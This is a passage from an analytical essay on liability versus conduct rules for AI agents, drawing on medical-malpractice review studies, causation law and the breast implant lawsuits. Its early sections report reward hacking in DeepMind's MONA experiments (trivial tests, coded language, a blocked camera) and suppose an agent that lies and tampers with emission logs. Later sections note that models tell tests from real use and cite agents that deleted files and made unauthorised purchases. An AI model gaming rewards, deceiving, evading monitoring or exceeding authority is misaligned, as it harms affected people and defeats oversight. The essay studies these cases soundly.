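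The overseer in DeepMind's grid game was also unusually good, since its approval came from a calculation of the correct strategy. Heath replaced it with a simple program that had learned from examples which actions to approve. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it played as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath ran far fewer training steps than DeepMind, and an agent that fails at almost everything has little chance to cheat, so the result may reflect short training more than MONA. Even so, advance approval is useful only to the extent that the person or program giving it judges actions well.

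### Why both results can hold

Farquhar and colleagues regard a misleading answer in the shopping experiment as a one-step hack, which MONA can't prevent. Seeing the outcome helps there because the chatbot can't change facts such as whether a television has 8K resolution, so an honest answer is the only reliable way to get a good rating. In the programming, loan and camera tasks, however, the agent could affect how the outcome turned into a reward, so rewarding results also rewarded writing trivial tests, using coded language and blocking the camera.

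The agent at the gas plant might assure the neighbours that a release was harmless, and their later illnesses could expose the lie. It might also move the air sampler or keep a misleading emissions log so that nobody connected the illnesses with the plant. A penalty for proven illness would discourage the agent from lying but give it a reason to tamper with the log.

In more recent work, researchers still look for ways to learn from consequences. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026), a "teacher" version of a model reassesses an action using the task and what followed, and a "student" version learns from that reassessment. The teacher is needed because a bad result doesn't reveal what the agent should have done. An award of damages has the same limitation, because it shows a plant's operators what a leak cost but not which valve to buy.

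Neither main experiment measured how accurate courts are. In the shop, nobody had to prove whether the television had 8K resolution, because the researchers had listed its features in a table. Nobody disputed what had caused the customer's disappointment, and a formula determined how large it was. In DeepMind's experiments, programs gave the rewards, and no claimant or opposing lawyer could point out the blocked camera. A court might catch tricks that those programs missed. It might also accept a false log that the shop's table would have contradicted. The rewards also changed the models directly, whereas damages affect an AI agent only through the company that pays them.

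The experiments suggest a way to divide the work between judging conduct and charging for harm. An inspector could approve in advance anything that affects the evidence, such as where the air samplers go and who can edit the emissions log, and the plant could pay for any harm the evidence later revealed. The agent would then have less chance to hide harm, and the inspector would not need to know the best way to run the plant.

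## Medical injuries: is harm judged more reliably than fault?

In the chatbot shop, a table of product features settled every dispute. Doctors who review hospital records have no such table, and must judge from notes, charts and test results whether medical care hurt the patient. In many studies they have also judged, from the same file, whether the care was at fault. Because the same reviewers use the same evidence for both, medicine is a good place to compare findings of harm with judgments of conduct.

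Most of these studies count "adverse events", injuries caused by medical care and not by the underlying disease, so identifying one requires a judgment about cause. Fault is judged separately. Brennan, Leape and colleagues (1991), in *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients*, the first report of the Harvard Medical Practice Study, describe a patient who had a stroke during an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. This was an adverse event without negligence, because the patient needed the examination and the doctors did it properly. In another case, an adverse event with negligence, doctors perforated a woman's uterus and tore her colon during an abortion, then sent her home in severe pain without examining her.

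### Agreement beyond chance

At the university hospital in Maastricht, the Netherlands, nurses screen the record of every patient who dies. If they find a warning sign, a specialist studies the record and presents it to a committee, which decides whether there was an adverse event. Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, gave the committee 50 records it had judged before and hid its earlier conclusions.

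| | Second review: adverse event | Second review: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review: adverse event | 22 | 3 | 25 |
| First review: none | 6 | 19 | 25 |
| Total | 28 | 22 | 50 |

The two reviews matched on 22 + 19 = 41 records, or 82%. Some of those matches would have happened by luck. The committee found an adverse event in 50% of the records the first time and 56% the second. If it had scattered those findings at random, it would have found an event both times in 0.50 × 0.56 = 28% of records and neither time in 0.50 × 0.44 = 22%, for a total of 50%. Kappa measures how much of the remaining gap the reviewers closed:

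*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Here that is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64.

A kappa of 0.64 measures agreement beyond chance, not how often the committee was right, and estimating accuracy from it requires an assumption about the errors. Suppose that half of the records really contain an adverse event, and that each of two reviewers is right about any record with probability *q*, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability *q² + (1 − q)²*. Chance agreement is one half, so kappa is *(2q − 1)²*, and a kappa of 0.64 means that each reviewer is right 90% of the time. But reviewers can make the same mistake, and in Maastricht the same committee judged the records twice, so 90% is probably too high.

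The committee also judged whether each adverse event was potentially preventable, meaning that, in retrospect, some measure could have prevented it. This test is looser than the one for negligence and encourages hindsight. Agreement on preventability was low (kappa = 0.32).

The more telling comparison is between records that the same specialist presented both times and records that a different specialist presented the second time. With different doctors, kappa was 0.66 for the presence of an adverse event and 0.03 for preventability. They agreed about preventability in 5 cases out of 11, which is about what coin tosses would produce. With the same doctor, kappa was 0.61 for the event and 0.64 for preventability. (The paper gives the raw agreement behind that last figure as 57%, which must be a slip, since kappa can never exceed raw agreement. Its other numbers imply 10 cases out of 12.)

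So each doctor seemed to apply a consistent standard of preventability, but the standard varied from doctor to doctor. Klein and colleagues blame this on the lack of an agreed definition. But eleven cases are very few, and the confidence interval for the 0.03 runs from 0 to 0.55.

### Two larger tests

The Harvard study covered 30,121 records from 51 hospitals in New York State in 1984. Nurses and records analysts screened them, and pairs of doctors independently reviewed the 7,743 that showed a warning sign. Brennan and colleagues estimated that 3.7% of hospital stays involved an adverse event, and that negligence caused 27.6% of those events. They defined negligence much as a court would, as care below the standard the community expects of its doctors.

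To check reliability, a second team reviewed 318 of the records. The two reviews agreed on whether there was an adverse event in 89% of records and on whether there was negligence in 93%. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61 for adverse events and only 0.24 for negligence. Kappa was lower for negligence, despite the higher raw agreement, because negligence was rarely found. One review found it in 16 records and the other in 13, so they would have agreed on 91% of records even if each had assigned its findings at random, almost always that there was no negligence. The records that matter are therefore those in which at least one review found something. At least one review found negligence in 25 records, and both found it in only four of these. At least one found an adverse event in 69 records, and both did in 35.

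This probably exaggerates how much harder fault is to judge. A reviewer who sees no injury cannot find that negligence caused one, so a disagreement about harm can also produce a disagreement about fault. The doctors also rated the strength of the evidence, and many of their disagreements were about how strong it was. When Brennan and colleagues counted any evidence of negligence, instead of requiring negligence to be more likely than not, kappa rose to 0.49.

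The totals matter more than kappa for the economists' argument that verdicts need only be right on average. They were close, with 56 adverse events in one review and 48 in the other. A hospital that paid for each negligent injury would have owed a similar amount under either team's review, though for mostly different patients. However, both teams applied the same method to the same records, so a shared bias could have moved both totals.

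Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006), in *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, randomly sampled 1,452 closed claims (lawsuits and other demands for compensation) from five American insurers. A doctor in the relevant specialty spent an average of 1.6 hours on each file, deciding whether there was an injury and then rating whether medical error had caused it, from 1 (little or no evidence) to 6 (virtually certain). A score of 4 or more counted as error. A second doctor, who did not know the first one's conclusions, reviewed about a tenth of the files.

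Reviewers agreed more about injury (kappa 0.78) than about error (0.63). However, the confidence interval for error was very wide (0.12 to 0.74) and overlapped the interval for injury (0.65 to 0.90). Agreement about error also varied by type of claim. Kappa was 0.80 for surgery, 0.76 for medication, 0.56 for obstetrics and 0.42 for missed or delayed diagnoses. Surgeons who read files about operations agreed about error slightly more than reviewers in general agreed about injury.

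The comparison also has two weaknesses. Reviewers only had to find a bad outcome to record an injury, and they considered whether the care had caused it when judging error. Much of what a court would call harm is therefore counted here as fault. In addition, 97% of the claims involved an injury. If the re-reviewed files were typical, only four or five of the 148 lacked one, so the 0.78 for injury depends heavily on how the reviewers judged those few.

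In all three studies, reviewers agreed more about harm than about fault. But some of the same people worked on more than one study (Troyen Brennan is an author of both American ones), and the gap in agreement is large only where the samples are small or negligence is rare.

### When the cause is unclear

Agreement about harm can be just as poor when it is unclear what made the patient ill. *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization* (Okoniewska, Santana and colleagues, 2016) describes a Canadian trial in which interviewers telephoned 1,347 patients a month after they had gone home. Of these, 469 reported a problem, such as a new or worsening symptom or an unexpected visit to a doctor. Two doctors from a group of three reviewed each of 369 reports, using the patient's account and the discharge summary. Each doctor first decided independently whether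 medical care or the illness had caused the outcome.

One pair of doctors agreed in 52% of cases, for a kappa of 0.14. The other two pairs had kappas of 0.30 and 0.33. At this stage the doctors were judging only what caused the outcome, not whether anyone could have prevented it, and they agreed about as poorly as the Harvard teams had on negligence.

After the pairs discussed the cases and rated them again, kappa rose to between 0.62 and 0.76. But the second ratings were no longer independent, and some reviewers may have just given in to a more stubborn partner. Klein and colleagues cite a study from 2000 in which discussion raised overall reliability only from 0.36 to 0.40. Discussion may lead two reviewers to agree with each other without bringing them closer to what a different pair would have decided. Juries also reach their verdicts by discussion, so a unanimous jury is weaker evidence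 than twelve people who reached the same answer separately.

In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients* (2013), Klopotowska, Wierenga and colleagues looked for harm from drugs in 250 Dutch patients aged 65 or more, who took an average of eleven drugs while in hospital. A doctor and a pharmacist read each record separately and then compared their findings. They found 118 harmful events, but only the doctor had spotted 32 of them and only the pharmacist had spotted 28. When the same two people reviewed 25 of the patients again a year later, kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.74. When a different doctor and pharmacist, trained in the same method, reviewed practically the same 25, kappa was 0.24.

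A frail patient on eleven drugs has many possible causes for a fall in blood pressure, and experts with different training will notice different ones. The case resembles Henderson's man in the basement with his pasta, beer and lathe. The cancers around the sterilisation plant also have many possible causes, so they are more like these cases than like a perforated uterus.

Fault is sometimes easier to judge than it was in Maastricht. *Methods for evaluating adverse drug event preventability in emergency department patients* had a far larger sample, with 1,356 ratings. Clinicians agreed on whether drug harm was preventable with a kappa of 0.53 to 0.55, whichever of three sets of criteria they used. They agreed better on this than the two Dutch teams did on whether there was any drug harm. Their agreement was lower, at 0.30 to 0.40, when they had to separate "definitely" from "probably" preventable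 harm.

*Prevalence of Adverse Events in Mexico*, published in 2026, reports agreement close to that in the Harvard study 35 years earlier. An experienced nurse independently reviewed 35 records from three hospitals, and kappa for the presence of an adverse event was 0.59, compared with 0.61 in the Harvard study.

### No answer key

All of these numbers come from comparing reviewers with each other. Hanskamp-Sebregts (2016) examined about 4,000 articles on record review and found that researchers had extensively tested the reliability of its two main methods, but that data on their validity "completely lack", so nobody had shown that the adverse events reviewers find are the ones that happened.

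It's hard to see how anyone could show that judgments of harm are closer to reality than judgments of fault, because there is rarely a better source than the record to check them against. The doctors and nurses whose care is in question write that record. If a nurse gives the wrong dose and doesn't write it down, every reviewer will miss it, and they will still agree with one another. The Maastricht committee found three more adverse events on its second pass than on its first, and Klein and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether it had found them all.

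The one partial check on reviewers' judgments of negligence is a follow-up of Harvard patients who sued, mentioned in *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado* (Studdert, Thomas and colleagues, 2000). In 43 of 46 cases, the reviewers' judgments closely matched those of experts whom insurers later consulted. The insurers had money at stake and could use any information the dispute had uncovered, so this is better evidence than a second reading of the same file. However, it still compares one set of expert opinions with another.

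The lack of an answer key affects judgments of harm and fault differently. A drug either caused a patient's bleeding or didn't, even if nobody can find out which, but whether the bleeding was preventable depends partly on what people choose to count as preventable. Klein and colleagues want an international definition, which might well raise kappa. Hospitals could then predict penalties better, but the higher agreement would show that reviewers were following the same rule, not that they had learned anything new about the patients.

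### Which claims get paid

Reviewers' opinions cost a hospital nothing unless payments follow them. Studdert and colleagues compared the two.

| What the reviewer found | Claims | Paid | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injury | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Injury, but no error | 515 | 145 | 28% |
| Injury due to error | 889 | 653 | 73% |

About 3% of the claims involved no injury, and 37% of those with an injury that reviewers could assess involved no error. Overall, 73% of claims ended as the reviewer thought they should. The likelihood of payment rose from 19% to 84%, increasing with each step on the six-point scale for strength of evidence of error.

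Because more than half of the claims led to payment and most involved an error, payments made at random at the same rate would have matched the reviewers' findings about 51% of the time. The kappa between actual payment decisions and the reviewers' findings, which corrects for this chance agreement, is about 0.45, lower than the 0.63 between two reviewers.

The true figure may be even lower, because the files showed how each claim had ended. Studdert and colleagues could not remove this information, so they told reviewers to ignore it. A doctor who knows that an insurer paid $500,000 may be more likely to see an error. Some of the 73% could therefore come from the payments' influence on reviewers rather than from insurers paying claims on their merits.

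The mistakes also favoured defendants overall. Insurers paid nothing on 236 claims that did involve an error, and paid on 151 that involved no error or no injury. The mistaken payments were smaller, averaging $313,205 where there was an injury but no error, against $521,560 for claims with an error. If the 236 unpaid claims were worth as much as the paid ones, defendants avoided paying about $123 million and overpaid about $45 million. On that rough assumption, they paid a little over four fifths of what they owed in total. At that rate, our plant in the earlier table would still have bought the valves. However, claims took an average of five years from injury to resolution, and every dollar of compensation came with another 54 cents for lawyers, experts and other overheads.

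*Relation between negligent adverse events and the outcomes of medical-malpractice litigation* (1996), an earlier study by Brennan's group, followed 51 suits by patients from the Harvard Medical Practice Study over ten years and had much bleaker findings.

| What reviewers had found | Suits | Ended in the plaintiff's favour |
|---|---|---|
| No adverse event | 24 | 10 (42%) |
| Adverse event without negligence | 13 | 6 (46%) |
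| Adverse event due to negligence | 9 | 5 (56%) |

The severity of a patient's disability predicted who got money, but negligence did not. Plaintiffs succeeded in 7 of the 8 cases that involved disability. This is weak support for penalties for harm, because the defendants also lost 10 of the 24 cases in which the reviewers thought medical care had injured nobody. Payments that depend on how sick the patient is, whatever the cause, give a hospital a reason to avoid very sick patients but no reason to be careful.

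The numbers are tiny, though. If two of the five successful negligence suits had failed, that group would have had the lowest success rate of the three. Baker (2005), in *Reconsidering the Harvard Medical Practice Study Conclusions*, judged that the finding had very weak support and that a large body of research on closed claims contradicted it. Peters (2007), in *The Fairness of Malpractice Settlements*, also found that settlements in other studies track the strength of the plaintiff's case. He thinks this is to be expected, because settling claims is insurers' business and they lose money if they misjudge them. A 2022 analysis of 1,399 Japanese lawsuits, *Impact of System and Diagnostic Errors on Medical Litigation Outcomes*, likewise found that doctors were more likely to lose cases involving diagnostic or system errors, although they were also more likely to lose if they worked in a clinic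 or a small hospital.

The 1996 study has one advantage over the larger 2006 study. Its reviewers worked from hospital records, which don't show who later received a settlement, so the payments could not have influenced them. Still, the 2006 study's 1,452 claims, together with a body of similar findings, are stronger evidence than the 1996 study's 46 finished lawsuits. Payments probably follow fault among the claims that people bring, though less closely than the 73% suggests.

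### Injuries that never become claims

Very few injured patients bring a claim. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) matched the Harvard records with malpractice claims from across New York State. Of 280 patients with negligent injuries, eight had filed a claim. After weighting the sample to represent the state, they estimated the rate at 1.53%, with a confidence interval from 0 to 3.2%.

The share of negligently injured patients who seek compensation is lower than the statewide totals might suggest. The state had about 27,000 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims, or one claim for every 7.6 injuries, but most of the claims in the sample came from patients whose care the reviewers had not found negligent.

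Utah and Colorado had far fewer lawsuits per doctor than New York, but the results there were almost the same. Studdert and colleagues reviewed 14,700 hospital records from 1992 and found 161 negligent injuries. Only four of those patients filed claims, so 97% did not. Another 14 patients filed claims without having suffered a negligent injury, and ten of them had no adverse event.

The finding that 14 of 18 claims were mistaken is hard to reconcile with the 2006 study, in which most claims involved an error. But the samples differed, 18 claims are very few, and the reviewers had different evidence. In Utah and Colorado they saw only the hospital record, while in the 2006 study they saw everything the insurer had collected, including how the claim had ended. Baker argues that the Harvard data are equally consistent with most claims being reasonable. So careful reviewers with different files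 can reach opposite conclusions about whether patients sue for good reason, even though reviewers with the same file usually agree.

The finding that most victims never file a claim is much more reliable. Baker considers it well supported by studies with very different methods. It would also hold if the reviewers had made many errors. If half of the 161 injuries were not due to negligence, and none of those patients filed a claim, then 4 of about 80 actual victims of negligence filed one and 95% did not.

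Patients who stay silent after a negligent injury differ from people who sue. In Colorado, Studdert and colleagues compared 109 negligently injured patients who did not claim with 256 people who did. The silent patients averaged 60 years old and the claimants 41. Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65, covered 58% of the silent patients and 16% of the claimants. After adjusting for other differences, the odds of staying silent were seven times as high for patients 75 or older as for those aged 18 to 44, and about six times as high for patients with a minor disability as for those with a major one. The odds were 3.6 times as high for patients on Medicaid, which covers people with low incomes, as for those with private insurance. Low income itself roughly doubled the odds, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

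Lawyers' fees explain part of this. American malpractice lawyers usually take a share of the award, much of which is typically for lost earnings. A retired patient has no earnings to lose and fewer years to be compensated for, so a lawyer may turn her away even if her case is strong. Some old people have trouble recognising that medical care, rather than age or illness, has made them worse. These patients never "name" the injury, in the terms of the naming, blaming and claiming framework that Studdert and colleagues borrow.

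Strict liability would solve only part of this problem. It should lead more patients to see a lawyer, but it would not help a patient who doesn't know that the hospital hurt her, or who lost no earnings. These gaps are systematic. They reduce what hospitals pay for the same kinds of patient every year, and a hospital could predict most of the gaps from an admission form.

### A weak signal is still a signal

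Mello and Hemenway (2004), in *Medical malpractice as an epidemiological problem*, calculate that a patient with a negligent injury is on average more than 20 times as likely to claim as a patient without one. They therefore object to the usual conclusion that lawsuits have almost nothing to do with negligence. Most claims can still come from patients without negligent injuries because those patients are far more numerous, just as even a good screening test for a rare disease produces mostly false positives.

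The Utah and Colorado figures show how this can be true even though 14 of the 18 claims were mistaken. Of the 161 negligently injured patients, 4 claimed (2.5%). Of the other 14,539 patients, 14 claimed (about 0.1%). The first rate is about 26 times the second, but the second group was so much larger that it still filed most of the claims.

This supports the idea that claims carry information about care, but as Mello and Hemenway point out, it gives much less support to the idea that claims deter negligence. If the hospitals had halved their negligent injuries, they would have faced about 16 claims instead of 18. An administrator deciding whether to pay for safer equipment would hardly notice the difference. These hospitals faced a claim for only one negligent injury in forty, while the plant that refused its filter paid for one harm in four.

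If a court multiplied each award by forty to make up the shortfall, it would also multiply any awards on the 14 mistaken claims. Hospitals would then owe enormous sums however careful they were, and some would stop treating the patients most likely to sue.

Record review could help count injured patients who never complain, since the researchers found 161 negligent injuries without relying on complaints. A regulator could sample records in the same way and charge each hospital for the adverse events found, so that injuries to old and poor patients would count as much as anyone else's. The charge would be only as accurate as the reviewers' judgments, and reviewers agree fairly well about obvious injuries but poorly about obscure ones. It would also give hospitals a reason to record less.

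## Deciding what caused a harm and what it is worth

Doctors who read the same hospital record mostly agree that a perforated uterus is an injury and that an operation caused it. They agree much less about what made a frail patient on eleven drugs ill. The cause was also hard to determine in Sue Kamuda's lawsuit against the Willowbrook plant. She clearly had cancer, but jurors had to decide whether gas from the plant had caused it and how much money would compensate her.

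### From a raised risk to one person's illness

General causation concerns groups. Epidemiologists compare people who breathed the gas with similar people who did not, and calculate the relative risk, *RR*, by dividing the rate of disease in the first group by the rate in the second. Specific causation concerns one person, and nobody can observe it directly. A court can estimate it from the group. If the gas adds new cases and does not merely bring old ones forward, the share of exposed patients who are ill because of it is

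*(RR − 1) / RR*

Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 people develop a certain lymphoma without exposure to the gas, and that 15 in every 10,000 of the plant's neighbours do. The relative risk is 1.5, and the gas caused 5 of the 15 cases, or 33%. A civil court asks whether the gas more likely than not caused this claimant's cancer. On these numbers alone, all 15 claimants would lose, and the plant would pay nothing for the five cancers it caused. If 25 in every 10,000 neighbours fell ill, the gas would have caused 15 of the 25 cases, or 60%. All 25 claimants would win, and the plant would also pay for the 10 cancers it did not cause.

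At any given level of pollution, these errors all favour the same side, so they don't cancel out. An operator who knew the relative risk could keep it just below 2, where the gas would cause almost half of the cancers and the plant would pay for none. A court can adjust the probability for a claimant's dose, age and family history, but only if someone has studied how much each of them matters.

### Silicone breast implants

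Courts can also get general causation wrong, and then every case that depends on it goes wrong in the same way. This probably happened in the American litigation over silicone breast implants.

In 1984 a jury ordered Dow Corning, the largest implant manufacturer, to pay Maria Stern $211,000 in compensation and $1.5 million in punitive damages. She claimed that her implants had given her an autoimmune disease, in which the immune system attacks the body. In 1991 Mariann Hopkins won $7.3 million for a disease of the connective tissue, which supports and joins the organs. Another jury awarded Pamela Johnson $25 million, $20 million of it punitive. She had no recognised autoimmune disease, and her own lawyers admitted that her symptoms, including fatigue, headaches and dizziness, could have been those of a bad flu.

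Some of the evidence at these trials was about the manufacturers' conduct. Stern's jury saw internal documents suggesting that Dow Corning knew its implants often ruptured and leaked. Johnson's jury heard about a speech in which the manufacturer's president urged employees along the "path to the good life". Neither piece of evidence shows that silicone causes disease. Nesson suspected that jurors find causation more readily when a defendant has behaved badly, and these verdicts are consistent with his suspicion but can't confirm it.

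By the end of 1993, Dow Corning faced more than 12,000 lawsuits. In March 1994 it and two other companies signed the largest product liability settlement in American history at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$3.75-Billion Settlement OKd in Implant Suits*. The deal, by then worth $4.25 billion, collapsed the following year because so many women applied. The Los Angeles Times' *5 Breast Implant Makers OK New Settlement* (1995) describes a partial replacement that offered women up to $250,000 each but did not include Dow Corning. Dow Corning went bankrupt and later proposed to pay $3.2 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *Dow Corning Agrees to Pay $3.2 Billion in Breast Implant Case* reports that more than 170,000 women had filed claims against the company, so the average payment would have been under $19,000. The payments lasted for decades. Debbeler's *Korean Claimants V. Dow Silicones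 Corp* notes that an appeals court agreed only in April 2025 that the company could stop funding the trust that paid claimants.

Meanwhile, at the request of Congress, the US health department had paid for an independent review of the science, the Institute of Medicine's *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants* (1999). It reviewed 17 epidemiological reports on connective tissue disease and noted that they consistently found no increase in risk. It estimated that at least 1.5 million American women had implants. If one woman in a thousand has a particular disease, 1,500 women with implants would have it even if implants were harmless, and each could truthfully tell a jury that she fell ill after her operation.

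Some doctors had proposed that silicone caused a new disease. But as the Institute of Medicine points out, the definition required the patient to have implants, so nobody could test whether the disease was more common among women who had them. The lawsuits also produced many diagnoses. One doctor, who got more than 90% of his patients from lawyers, concluded that implants had harmed 93% of the women he examined.

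The committee did find that implants often ruptured, hardened, became infected or caused pain, and that many women needed further operations. It called these local complications the main safety problem. Many claimants had therefore suffered harm from their implants, but the largest awards were for diseases that the implants probably hadn't caused.

### What later studies add

Critics did not accept the committee's conclusion. Zuckerman (1999), in *When The Subject is Breast Implants, How Much Information is Enough?*, objected that implant manufacturers or plastic surgeons had helped fund almost all of the 17 studies. Newer research has also reopened the question. A 2022 review, *Breast Implant-Associated Immunological Disorders*, describes a study by Watad and colleagues that compared 24,652 women with silicone implants to 98,604 similar women without them. The women with implants were more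 likely to have a diagnosis of an autoimmune or rheumatic disorder, with a hazard ratio of 1.45 (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.73).

If this ratio measures a real effect and works like a relative risk, implants would account for 31% of these illnesses (0.45 / 1.45), or 42% at the top of the confidence interval. So even if the juries of the 1990s were right that silicone can cause such diseases, a typical claimant would still fail to show that it probably caused hers.

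The ratio may also not measure a real effect. The study was cross-sectional, a design that often can't show whether the implant or the illness came first, and women with implants may simply see doctors more often. Gichuru, Raj and Gorantla (2024), in *Connective Tissue and Autoimmune Diseases Associated With Postsurgical Breast Augmentation*, still call the link contentious. A clean comparison is also hard to find. A 2025 review of what patients call *Breast Implant Illness* describes a dispute about women with saline-filled implants who fell ill. Some researchers take these cases as evidence against silicone as the cause, while others reply that those implants have silicone shells.

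Scientists have changed their minds about one disease, lymphoma. In 1999 the committee found no evidence connecting implants with any specific cancer. A 2023 cohort study, also titled *Breast Implant Illness*, says that researchers have since linked implants to lymphoma, although large studies have still found no association with connective tissue disorders. As Nesson said, general causation is open to this sort of correction. But the lymphoma finding doesn't vindicate awards for other diseases.

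The juries that found for claimants shared a mistaken or at least unproven belief that silicone implants cause autoimmune disease, so their errors did not average out. By the end of 1992, Dow Corning and two other companies had stopped selling the implants. An AI system that learned from the verdicts would have acquired the same belief.

### Judges as gatekeepers

In 1993, while these lawsuits were accumulating, the US Supreme Court changed how federal judges screen scientific testimony. *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* concerned two boys with birth defects whose mothers had taken Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Many courts had previously asked only whether an expert's method was generally accepted in the field. The Court told judges to examine the method themselves before a jury hears the expert. They should consider whether the theory has been tested, whether other scientists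 have reviewed it, how often the technique produces errors, and whether the field accepts it. The testimony must also "fit" the question in dispute. When the boys' case returned to the appeals court, they lost, partly because none of their experts would say that Bendectin more than doubled the risk of such defects.

Judge Robert Jones of the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon applied the new test to about seventy implant cases. In *Hall v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* (1996), he accepted the role of "gatekeeper" and described his procedure as probably unique in the federal courts. According to *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001), he appointed four scientific advisers, who heard or reviewed the evidence from both sides and reported to him separately. The immunologist, the rheumatologist and the biochemist found little support for the claimants' experts. Even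 with this neutral advice, Jones had to decide whom to believe. The epidemiologist thought that the claimants' epidemiologists had mostly reasoned as people in the field do, but Jones excluded their testimony as unreliable.

A second judge, Sam Pointer, was handling about 27,000 federal implant cases before trial. He appointed a panel to give videotaped testimony on general causation that courts across the country could use. The panel took three years and cost about $1 million, plus more than $1 million for lawyers to represent its scientists, or roughly $75 per case in total. Hooper and colleagues report that independent scientists later reached conclusions consistent with those of both panels. Hooper and colleagues still recommend such panels only for extraordinary cases, because it is hard to find qualified, willing people without conflicts of interest.

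The panels are good evidence that courts can get general causation right when they ask scientists who work for neither side. But the panels also had published studies to read. By 1996 researchers had compared large numbers of women with and without implants, which nobody had done when Stern won her case in 1984. *Daubert* requires judges to reject weak methods, and in a new field every available method may be weak. A family that believes a chatbot drove a child to suicide may find that no one has yet studied enough users to say how often this happens. Strict screening would then protect the developer whether or not the family was right. Before *Daubert*, too little screening let implant claimants win on poor evidence. The two mistakes favor opposite sides, but neither averages out across cases involving the same kind of harm.

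### Which choice, and whose

Harm from AI raises a further problem, because it is often hard to trace to particular design decisions or to a single responsible party (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusted together, so there may be no single faulty part to find, like a cracked bolt in a collapsed bridge.

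The cause of a harm can be easier to establish for AI than for cancer because investigators can sometimes run the event again, which nobody could do in Kamuda's case. Suppose an agent deleted a company's files, and someone kept the model, its instructions and a copy of the computer system it was working on. Investigators could repeat the task 1,000 times with the original instructions and 1,000 times with a warning added. If the agent deletes the files in 100 of the original runs but only 20 of the runs with the warning, the missing warning accounts for 80% of the deletions.

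This method is easy to apply to a missing warning, but testing a decision made early in training could mean training the whole model again. A model might also behave differently in the replay, since Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The percentages also need not add up to 100. If a warning would have prevented 80% of the deletions and asking the user for confirmation would have prevented 90% of the same deletions, the total is 170%. The replay can show that both omissions mattered, but it can't show how to divide the damages between the developer who left out the confirmation step and the customer who left out the warning.

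Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent committed him to a corporate sponsorship costing about $31,000. He had authorised the goal but not the expense, and the developer could hardly have foreseen this deal. Yao proposes that courts read the interaction log to find where the agent departed from what the user had approved. That should work well for the sponsorship if the log is complete and accurate. It works less well when an agent delegates. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks for a report on market trends. The agent creates several other agents to collect material, and they copy copyrighted work on a large scale. The user's request was innocent, the developer sells a general-purpose tool, and nobody can sue the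 agents.

California has passed a law that stops developers and users of an AI system from defending themselves simply by arguing that the system acted on its own. Courts must still divide responsibility among the people involved.

### How people pick a cause

Courts often rely on common sense to choose among causes, so it matters how ordinary people do it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies with British and American participants. Each participant read a short story in which human or AI hackers took money from bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how far each party had caused the losses. The second and third studies varied who chose the crime and who carried it out.

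| Story | Human's rating | AI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to hack the accounts | 82 | 62 |
| Human asks AI to make money, and AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the method | 48 | 78 |
| AI tells human to hack the accounts | 56* | 84* |

*In the last row the columns show the instructor, here the AI, and then the person who did the hacking.

When a human gave the order, the human scored 82 and the AI that obeyed scored 62. When an AI gave the same order, it scored only 56, and the human who obeyed scored 84. Participants therefore rated the same act as more of a cause when a human did it. They were probably not just asking what would have happened otherwise. In the first story, they thought the losses about equally unlikely without the human's contribution and without the AI's, yet they still rated the human as much more of a cause. (The sample for the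 first three stories doesn't quite add up, with 159 people recruited and 162 analysed, but three people could hardly produce gaps this wide.)

The fourth study added a developer who had either ignored worrying security tests or never run them. Participants rated the developer as a major cause, and the user's ratings fell while the AI's hardly changed. In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the user's rating fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so a higher score for one did not require a lower score for another.

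This result is worrying for courts because a lawyer can choose how many parts to describe. But all five studies used variations on one crime, nobody deliberated, and the stories stated exactly what each party had done. In a trial, the parties would dispute those facts, and jurors might also receive instructions that make them more careful.

### Dividing the blame when the AI can't pay

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied where the blame goes when jurors blame an AI system that cannot legally be at fault. They asked 199 American mock jurors to each judge two of four accidents, which involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. The jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI. They then learned that the AI was not a legal person and had to divide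 the fault again without it.

About 36% of the jurors who passed an attention check blamed the AI in at least one case. Three of them first divided the fault for the leaked manuscript in the same way, but their final divisions differed. The last column shows how much of a $100,000 loss the victim could recover if the court deducted the victim's own share of the fault.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI | Victim recovers |
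|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | |
| First juror, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | | $90,000 |
| Second juror, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | | $88,000 |
| Third juror, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | | $75,000 |

The first juror gave all of the AI's share to the company. The second raised everyone's share in proportion. The third more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the company's, although the story had not changed. In 73% of the divisions that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user. In 27%, they received more than a proportional increase would have given them.

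Nguyen and colleagues call this leakage, which suggests that the company should have absorbed the AI's share. That position is reasonable, since employers answer for their employees in this way, but no fact about the manuscript determines where the AI's 15% should go. The experiment shows that jurors lack a shared rule, not that most of them misread the evidence.

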